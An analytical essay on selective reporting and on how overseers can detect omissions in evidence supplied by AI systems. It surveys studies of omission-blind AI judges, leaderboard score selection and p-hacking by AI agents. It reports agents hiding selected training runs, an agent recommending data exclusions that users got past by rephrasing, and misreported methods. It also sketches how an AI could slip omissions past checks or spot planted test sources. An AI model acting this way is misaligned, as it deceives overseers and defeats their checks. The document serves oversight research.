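Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent studies of one effect, each with the same standard error, and reports only the largest z-statistic. On average, it exceeds the true effect by 1.87 standard errors. A reader who knows there were 20 studies can subtract this amount. The corrected figure has a standard deviation of 0.53, compared with 1 for a single study chosen at random, because the largest of 20 normal draws varies less than one draw. It is about as precise as the average of three or four random studies, but much less precise than the average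 of all 20, which has a standard deviation of 0.22.

If the reported z-statistic is 2.17, the corrected estimate is 0.30, a difference from zero that chance could easily explain. A reader who thought only one study had been run would calculate p = .03 and conclude that the effect was probably real.

Whether selected results are more informative than random ones depends on the distribution of chance errors. If very large errors are more common than under a normal curve, as with an exponential distribution, the largest result can be less informative than a random one. The reader also has to allow for the selection, as the evaluator does in Di Tillio and colleagues' model, where the sender reports the largest results. If the sender could report as many results as they wanted, they would end up disclosing everything, because the evaluator would assume that any withheld result was unfavourable.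 An evaluator may still prefer to see only a few results if reading more takes effort, since the best few from a large enough number can be more useful than a larger random set.

### Knowing the denominator

To judge a reported result, readers need to know how many analyses the researchers ran. Suppose a researcher tests 20 unrelated outcomes of a treatment that has no effect and reports only the smallest p-value, which is .03. The probability that at least one of the 20 p-values would be .03 or lower is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%.

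| Number of tests | Chance that the smallest p-value is .03 or lower, with no effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 50 | 78% |

The lowest of 20 p-values would have to be about .0026 to be as convincing as a single p-value of .05. The 46% figure is too high if the tests are correlated, as analyses of the same data usually are, so an adjustment that assumes independence is cautious.

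This calculation needs only one reported result and a count, while the projection test may need thousands of results. The count also helps with selection that does not show up in the t-curve. If readers knew that every researcher had run two analyses and reported the larger z-statistic, they could subtract 0.56 from the average and recover the true average of zero. In the editor example, a record of submissions would show that half the results had gone unpublished. Copas and Jackson's bound on publication bias also needs a count, as Faridani notes.

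Counting trials can also show that some evidence remains after selection. Journals published two trials of the antidepressant vilazodone, both successful, but five others went unpublished. If the drug did nothing, two trials would both succeed by chance about once in 1,600 times, and at least two of seven would succeed about once in 80. The unpublished trials make the evidence much weaker, but a reader who knew about them would still have some reason to think the drug works.

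The count has to be accurate, however. A trial registry can show how many trials a company started, but it rarely records how many ways researchers analysed each one. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found that ordinary choices can allow thousands of analyses. A researcher who reports one trial and one result may have tried any number of analyses, and readers who assume there was only one would make the mistake that the count is meant to prevent.

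## Can AI reviewers notice what an AI has left out?

Statistical tests for missing results need a large set of results, or at least an accurate count of the analyses behind them. An overseer, the person or system that must judge evidence supplied by an AI, may have neither. Often the overseer has only one document, such as a summary of the research on a question. The simplest alternative is to ask a second AI model whether the document leaves anything out.

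AI systems do produce one-sided accounts of research. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), a study of research agents (AI systems that search for evidence and write reports), reviews several examples. In 2025 Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten language models on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts, and AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise. A summary can overgeneralise by leaving out a qualification, such as the subtype of a disease that a trial covered. A 2026 evaluation called DeepTRACE found that research agents gave one-sided answers to debated questions.

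Checking the citations would not catch an omission. Suppose ten trials tested a drug and three found a benefit. A summary that accurately described only those three would pass a check of every claim against its source.

### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could list the lines deleted from a document when they had both the original and the shortened copy. The copies were missing about a tenth of the lines, and the 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code.

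The score, called F1, combines the share of deleted lines that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. If a poem is missing 50 lines and a model lists 40, of which 30 are correct, it has found 60% of the missing lines and 75% of its answers are correct. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 67%.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
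| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87% | 95% | 31% | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 73% | 96% | 40% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 58% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 59% | 29% | 40% |

A simple program that compares the two versions line by line would get every answer right. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for an overseer worried about a single omitted result.

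Additions were much easier to find than deletions. When Fu's team inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code changes. With deletions, the same models scored 30% to 74% on the poems and 29% to 36% on the code. Using *Harry Potter* probably exaggerates the gap, since a line from it stands out in computer code even without the original for comparison.

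Fu and colleagues think the cause is that attention, the mechanism language models use to draw on relevant parts of a text, has nothing to draw on where a line was deleted. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. The average scores of the three models rose from 67% to 83%, from 36% to 52% and from 40% to 62%. This supports their explanation, but an overseer can't add these markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

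The best score on the project leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* is still 71%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, so these results indicate little about how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

Fu's team acknowledges that a model could score perfectly on exact deletions and still fail to notice missing evidence or a missing step in an argument. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this harder task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes written by AI scribes, programs that turn a recorded medical consultation into a note for the patient's record. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual automated check is a second language model, called a judge, that receives the transcript and the note and flags problems.

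The team works at Composo and discloses that it builds AI evaluation tools commercially. It also designed one of the methods the study recommends. However, the main finding does not favour the company, since the judge from its own production system was among those that could barely detect omissions. The team has released the benchmark, the prompts and the judgements.

Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for existing sets of simulated consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, so the team could not use the notes as an answer key. Instead, they listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note to match, and made a copy with one planted error. In the resulting 500 pairs of notes, the error was an omission in 298 and added or altered content in 202. Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts in the repaired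 notes appeared more than once. Of 126 attempts at complete removal, only 71 passed the team's checks.

Fox and colleagues then tested eight judges, one for each combination of three choices. Each judge checked either the note's accuracy alone or its accuracy and completeness. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The team ran it once, or eight times with the answers combined.

They measured discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below its clean twin. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.50. A real overseer has no clean twin for comparison, so they also measured how often each judge flagged a single note with an omission and how often it flagged a clean one. These figures cover the 495 pairs that the team kept for evaluation.

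| Judge | Discrimination, added or altered content | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes/no, one run | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy, yes/no, eight runs | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy, score, one run | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy, score, eight runs | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, one run | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
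| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, eight runs | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, one run | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight runs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The four accuracy judges were not told to look for omissions, so their failure is unsurprising. The other four were, and the best of them still ranked only 63% of the pairs correctly. Asking the judge for a yes or no on completeness made it flag far more notes, including nearly a third of the clean ones.

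All eight judges used models from one family. Two of the designs, run with a Gemini model, again did far better on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). One of these designs flagged about 20% of notes with omissions while flagging at most 3.6% of clean notes, so the choice of model matters.

Human reviewers do not seem to share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Joshua Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, about the same rate as for factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only a rough guide, and physicians who miss that many omissions are not a reliable safeguard either.

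### Remedies that failed

Changing what the judge checked, how it answered or how many times it ran raised discrimination by about 0.05 at most on average. Changing the wording did little more. The company's own judge was instructed that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, but the judge also flagged 12% of clean notes.

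Fox's team also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a judge's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. For one judge, the best rewrite improved discrimination by 5 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but reduced it by 2 points on 47 new ones. The program had selected a lucky result, much as a researcher does by reporting the best of several analyses.

Letting the judge reason before answering helped more, raising one judge's discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. But its performance on added or altered content also improved, so the gap between the two remained.

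### Listing the facts first

Replacing the open question with a series of specific ones partly worked. The judge first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks whether each one is in the note. A missing allergy leaves no trace in the note, but the question "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" has a definite answer.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions. The first is a pipeline of separate steps:

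1. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without access to the note, about 39 on average.
2. Another removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is present in the note.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The second version lists and checks in a single prompt, which came from the rewriting program. This prompt performed poorly until the team gave the model room to reason. They ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if it scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two runs.

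| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Notes with critical omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

These improvements are useful, but if 30% of notes contained an omission, a note that passed the single prompt's check would still have a 22% chance of containing one. A flagged note would have a 72% chance.

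Most of the improvement came from judging each fact separately. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, it reached 0.79. Averaging those verdicts hides omissions, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. In one test, the rule based on critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

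The pipeline resembles the way Fox's team built the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage. However, a cruder fact-by-fact method with different prompts had similar discrimination. Fox, a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. He did not know which had given which verdict, and he agreed with the pipeline every time. But he is the lead author, and the team worked out the flagging rules for both methods after seeing some of the results.

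The rules also worked less well on real notes. The team tried them on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission that an earlier study had verified. The pipeline flagged 52% of those 87 notes and 22% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Real notes leave out more facts overall, and some of the other flagged notes may have had omissions that the earlier study missed. After the team used the real notes to reset the single prompt's threshold, the prompt caught 32% of the omissions and flagged 5% of the other notes.

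### Omissions that escaped both methods

Both methods failed when the deleted fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might record a finding under "Examination" and mention it again in the diagnosis. If someone deletes the first statement, the judge can still find the fact, although the section where a doctor would look for it is now incomplete.

| What remained of the deleted fact | Notes | Flagged by the single prompt |
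|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 53% |
| A fragment | 86 | 28% |
| A full restatement | 57 | 7% |
| Clean notes, for comparison | 112 | 6% |

The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes that had a full restatement. These omissions lose the least information, so a judge is arguably right to ignore them. But they matter if the reader relies on one section, as readers of a research report often rely on its abstract.

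The planted omissions were not chosen to mislead, and an AI that knew how these checks work could exploit their gaps. When summarising drug trials, it could leave an unfavourable trial out of its results and conclusion but mention it once in a list of studies. A check that looks only for a mention of the trial would miss this. The AI could also leave out many facts that are individually minor. When Fox's team extended the pipeline's rule to facts of moderate importance, the pipeline caught 59% of the omissions but flagged 36% of clean notes, because good notes routinely leave such facts out.

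### Reviewing without the source

Every judge in these studies had the complete source. Both methods that partly worked start by listing what the source contains, so an overseer who has only the AI's summary cannot use them in the same way.

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to identify, without a source to check against, information whose absence from a medical chatbot's answer could harm the patient. The average number of omissions reported depended on which model wrote the answer and which one judged it. Without an answer key, nobody could tell which judge was most accurate. The judges were small models, and stronger ones would know more medicine.

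A judge might know from general knowledge that an answer about a drug should mention its common side effects, but not that the company ran five unsuccessful trials. Fox and colleagues cite Wenhui Chen and colleagues (2026), who found in non-clinical tasks that a reviewer can question only the candidates it can name. An overseer without the source therefore has to find candidates elsewhere, such as in a trial registry or through an independent search.

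## Which statistical checks could reveal omissions in AI-supplied evidence?

An overseer may be able to detect omissions by running statistical tests on the evidence an AI supplies. The tests meta-analysts use require many comparable results, a known standard error for each, and a known form of selection, such as a preference for significant results. Some AI-supplied evidence meets these conditions, but a set of quoted passages usually meets none of them.

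Suppose an overseer asks an AI whether a pesticide harms bees and receives twelve passages, nine of which say it does not. One passage describes a field survey, another gives a regulator's opinion and a third reports a laboratory test at a high dose. The passages have no common measure of effect and few give a standard error, so the overseer cannot draw a funnel plot or calculate power. The AI may have preferred passages that were recent, emphatic or close to the overseer's view, and none of these preferences would cause a jump in the distribution of z-statistics at 1.96.

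Even if all twelve passages reported trials with effects and standard errors, an asymmetric funnel plot would not show that the AI had omitted any. Unfavourable trials may already have been missing from the journals when the AI began its search, as happened with antidepressants.

| Condition | Twelve quoted passages | 400 A/B tests run by an agent | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable results | No | Yes | Yes, within one benchmark |
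| Known standard errors | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if the number of questions is known |
| Known form of selection | No | Usually a preference for significance | Often the best of an unknown number of attempts |

If an agent reported 400 A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users, an overseer could look for omissions by comparing the number of z-statistics just above 1.96 with the number just below it. Benchmark scores also have standard errors, about 1.4 percentage points for a model that answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. But reporting only the highest score from several attempts may leave no trace in the scores, so the overseer has to find out how many attempts there were.

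### The best of 27 private models

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models, run by LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the team counted 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but found none from academic laboratories.

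Picking the best of several scores inflates the result. Scores on the site had 95% intervals of roughly 20 points either side, so their standard error was about 10. If a company tested 27 equally good models, the best score would exceed their shared true score by about 20 points on average. Real variants differ in quality, and a company has good reason to release the best one, but its published score would still be partly due to luck.

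The published scores gave only a hint of the private tests. In November 2024 a Google model reached the top of the leaderboard, an OpenAI model replaced it six days later, and a different Google model took first place the next day. Singh and colleagues thought this unlikely unless Google was testing several versions at once.

The team first got direct evidence from the organisers. Several members worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models and noticed that visitors saw them less often than models from larger companies. When Cohere's researchers asked the organisers why, they learned that some companies were testing multiple variants privately. The team then collected about 5,800 battles from the site, recorded which models took part and how they identified themselves, and counted each company's private models.

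To measure the advantage, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that picks the best of several scores is exploiting that noise. LMArena's better argument is that new votes, which nobody has selected, keep arriving after release. Once a model has as many new votes as old ones, the inflation should have roughly halved.

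The two sides also disagree about the size of the inflation. Singh and colleagues give about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena fairly objects that these simulated figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimates an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By a rough calculation, chance alone would add about 14 points to the top score among 50 equally good models with that many votes, so LMArena's estimate is plausible if the variants are nearly identical.

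LMArena denies that the policy was secret or favoured large companies. It says that it published its testing rules in March 2024, that any company can submit variants if there is capacity, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Both parties have an interest in the dispute, because Cohere competes on the leaderboard LMArena runs.

If a model's developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena planned to label the model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted a stricter rule, under which the site would publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a few private variants, such as three, so that readers could correct for the selection themselves. Under LMArena's plan, readers would not know whether a score without the label was the best of ten or the only one.

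### Do AI agents p-hack?

AI agents can easily run an analysis many times and report the best result. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical machine-learning training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. After the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

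The problem also occurs in commercial A/B testing. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that in some sessions an agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing data from unfavourable days. Some users got round the agent's safeguards by asking whether there was a valid reason to exclude a particular date. The company now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions made after seeing the results, and experiments that were extended. The paper doesn't report how often the agent p-hacked.

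Agents do not always p-hack when they could. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers who reviewed an agent's logs and code found that it had dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people asked had expected it to p-hack or cherry-pick. The study covered only two research projects.

Two experiments tested whether a user's wishes change an agent's conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents one of two opposing beliefs about each of four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Twenty agents worked on each side of each question, and each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

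Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing results. On immigration, the gap between their results was 72% of the gap among human research teams with opposing views. The gap shrank but remained when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. They then tried different kinds of analysis and reported results that suited their beliefs better than their average analysis did.

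Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same immigration question to two newer agents and ran each 20 times per condition. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduced support for social policy did not detectably change their average estimates. Telling them to select the results that best matched the hypothesis changed the conclusions of one agent, Claude Code.

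| Instruction | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select results that match the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The experiments may disagree about the effect of stated beliefs partly because they measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared the single results that agents chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in each run, which hides an agent's choice of a preferred result. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral instruction.

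Claude Code's estimates hardly changed even when its verdicts did. When it was told to select, 12 of its 20 plans included no rule for deciding whether the data supported the hypothesis, and it declared support in at least 10 of those 12 runs. A test on the z-statistics would have missed this, so an overseer should ask for the decision rule before the agent sees any results.

Reviewing the final report did not solve the problem in Miao and colleagues' experiment either. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 analyses, and most human experts agreed for 31 of the 40 they checked. The team proposes instead an m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among the reasonable analyses of the same data. Agents generate many analyses, and the m-value is twice the share whose results are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. If that share is 2%,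 the m-value is .04.

One study used AI agents to produce 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration data for about $100 and compared them with 897 analyses by human researchers. The m-value measures how extreme a result is compared with the agents' results, and lower values are more extreme. If the researchers had chosen typical analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below .05, but 13.5% did, as did 40% of those with significant results. This is evidence of selective reporting across the whole set, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents had not tried, which could also make a result look extreme. A single low m-value is weak evidence against an individual researcher, since 5% of typical analyses would have one.

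*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) urges similar caution about individual papers. Its AI reanalysis found that one published paper had used the only one of several sample variants that gave a significant result. It notes that authors can have good reasons for such a choice that they did not fully document.

### Comparing citations with an independent search

Calculating the m-value requires a dataset to reanalyse. When an AI supplies passages or citations instead, an overseer can compare them with the results of a separate search. Suppose an AI concludes that a drug works and cites 19 sources. A separate search finds those 19 and 21 others, and a reviewer sorts all 40 by whether they support the conclusion.

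| | Cited by the AI | Not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting sources | 14 | 6 |
| Adverse sources | 5 | 15 |

Fisher's exact test calculates how often a split this uneven would occur if the AI had chosen its sources without regard to their findings. Of all the ways to choose 19 sources from 40, 0.5% include at least 14 supporting ones. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as common, so p is about .01.

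The test assumes that supporting and adverse sources are equally worth citing, which is the assumption most likely to fail first. If eight of the uncited adverse sources are brief conference abstracts that a careful reviewer would also leave out, the AI has cited 5 of the remaining 12 adverse sources, and p rises to .15. To avoid arguing about this afterwards, reviewers should judge each source's relevance and quality before they see which ones the AI cited.

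The check also depends on the separate search, because if both searches use the same model or search engine, they may miss the same adverse sources, which then never enter the table. AI systems can also be poor at deciding which papers are relevant. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) reports that 46 of 54 classifications by language models missed more than half of the relevant papers. Such errors only reduce the check's power if they are unrelated to what the papers found, but if a search misses adverse papers more often than other papers, the check will understate the AI's bias.

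A single answer rarely contains enough sources for this test. If an AI cites three of four supporting sources and one of four adverse ones, p is .49. If it does the same on ten questions, a test that combines the ten tables gives p below .0001. This is strong evidence that the AI's citations lean one way, but it does not identify a source that the AI should have cited. A significant result for one answer is not enough either, since up to ten of every 1,000 fair answers would have a p-value of .01 or less.

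Researchers already apply this kind of comparison to published papers. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) tested whether 1,122 reports on AI methods were more likely to give computing costs when the AI method outperformed its rival, and found no evidence that they were (p = .81). Applying the test to an AI's own citations is a proposal, and the numbers in the drug example are invented.

### Estimating what both searches missed

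The overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of how many sources both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (Loe and Jensen, 2015) applies this method to literature searches.

Suppose one search finds 40 sources, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The second search found half of the first search's 40 sources. If it found half of all the sources, there must be 60:

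total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together, the two searches found 50 different sources out of an estimated total of about 60, so about 10 are missing. The 95% interval for the total is about 50 to 70, so roughly 0 to 20 could be missing.

To look for bias, an overseer would estimate the total number of adverse sources from the overlap between the AI's citations and a separate search. If the AI cites five adverse sources, the separate search finds 12, and three appear in both, the estimated total is 20. With numbers this small, the interval would run from 14, the number already found, to about 27, so the overseer would need to combine results from many questions to get a useful answer. The AI could also have cited few adverse sources because they were hard to find, not because it concealed them.

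Estimating the total number of sources from the overlap between two searches assumes that one search's chance of finding a source does not depend on whether the other found it. This assumption is the first to fail, because prominent sources are easy for both searches to find. Suppose there are 100 sources, and each search finds 80% of the 40 prominent ones and 10% of the 60 obscure ones. Each search finds about 38 sources and they share about 26, so the estimated total is about 55. Together the searches find about 50 sources, so the estimate implies that about five are missing when the true number is about 50.

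An AI could exploit this by citing only adverse sources that any search would find. If all five of its adverse sources were among the 12 in the separate search, the estimated total would be 12, and the combined list would appear complete.

Several searchers can still omit the same records. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a review in which four human and AI screening procedures all discarded the same 209 of 1,131 records. A later run with another model kept 13 of these. Eleven were clearly irrelevant, but the reviewers could not confidently exclude the other two without reading the full papers.

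Reviewers have used capture–recapture on literature searches for decades, and *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) lists an example from 1996. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related formula to deciding when to stop a machine-assisted review. The formula uses repeated samples from one collection to estimate the number of unseen items. It squares the number of items seen exactly once, then divides by two times the number seen exactly twice.

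An overseer should do the calculation, since an AI may claim a method that it did not use. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which an agent was told to estimate the size of a document collection by capture–recapture. The agent named the method but scaled up from a small sample instead. In a corrected run, it drew 450 documents from one source and found 391 different ones, of which 336 appeared once and 51 twice. From these counts, Chao's formula would give about 1,100 unseen documents. The test examined whether an agent could use the method, and using it to look for omissions in an AI's evidence remains a proposal.

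### Planting evidence

An overseer who controls what the AI reads can add relevant adverse sources to the collection and check whether they appear in the summary. If the AI omits 10% of such sources, the chance that it includes all *n* planted ones is 0.9ⁿ. With 29 planted sources, that chance is just under 5%, so the overseer has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission.

| Share of adverse sources the AI leaves out | Planted sources needed for a 95% chance of at least one omission |
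|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

To tell whether the AI omits sources through carelessness or bias, the overseer also plants supporting sources that match the adverse ones in length, quality and prominence. An AI that omits 10% of both kinds is careless, but its selection is biased if it omits adverse sources more often.

Demonstrating bias takes far more sources than finding an omission. If the AI leaves out three of 29 adverse sources and none of 29 supporting ones, Fisher's test gives p = .24. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% omission rate from a 5% rate, the overseer would need about 430 sources of each kind. No single summary could include that many, so the overseer would have to spread them over hundreds of tasks. The result would show how the AI usually behaves on those tasks, but not whether a particular summary was complete.

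The first weakness of this check is that the AI may be able to tell planted sources from real ones. A made-up trial has no registry entry and no other paper cites it, so an AI with internet access could discover this, include the trial because it might be a test, and still leave out real trials. Real but little-known sources would be harder to recognise as planted. They would also avoid the risk of a made-up finding influencing a decision, though the overseer would have to know the subject well enough to choose them.

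Fox and colleagues planted omissions in clinical notes to test the AI judges that read them. Planting sources, by contrast, tests the AI that writes the summary. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use decoys to check numbers in papers written by AI agents. For each number, their program looks for the result in the agent's files that best matches the number's context, and compares it with nearby decoy values.

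In one study of misreporting by AI agents, about four-fifths of the unsupported numbers that researchers labelled did exist in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A simple search for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims that the study's checking program certified, but the program could certify only about a quarter of all claims. It also starts from the numbers in the paper, so it cannot find results that the agent left out.

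### Asking for opposite conclusions

An overseer can also ask the AI the same question twice, saying once that they hope the drug works and once that they hope it does not. If the AI cites different evidence, the overseer's hopes are influencing its selection.

AI answers vary from run to run, so one pair of answers shows little. If an AI cites a particular trial in 55% of its answers whatever the user hopes, two answers will differ on that trial about half the time. Suppose an overseer runs the question 20 times with a user who hopes the drug fails and 20 times with a user who hopes it works, and the AI cites an unfavourable trial in 16 of the first set and six of the second. Fisher's test gives p = .004, which is strong evidence that the user's hopes affect whether the AI cites that trial, if the overseer chose the trial in advance. Checking 50 trials and reporting only the one with the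 largest difference would be p-hacking.

A neutral version of the question would show which hope changes the answer. If the AI cites the unfavourable trial in 15 of 20 neutral answers, the hope that the drug works is probably leading it to omit the trial. If it cites the trial in only six, the hope that the drug doesn't work is probably leading it to include the trial.

The wording has to express a hope without asking for a one-sided case, because an AI that gives arguments against a drug when asked for them is not hiding anything. Researchers tried versions of this check on AI systems that analyse data in the two experiments with opposing or stated beliefs. For citations, an overseer would compare lists of sources instead of estimates. Claude Code's results suggest comparing the conclusions too, since these can change while the evidence stays the same.

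This check assumes that any bias follows the user's wishes. An AI that always favours its developer's products, or a view common in its training data, would omit the same sources in both versions and so appear unbiased. A separate search could reveal this kind of bias if the searcher does not share it.
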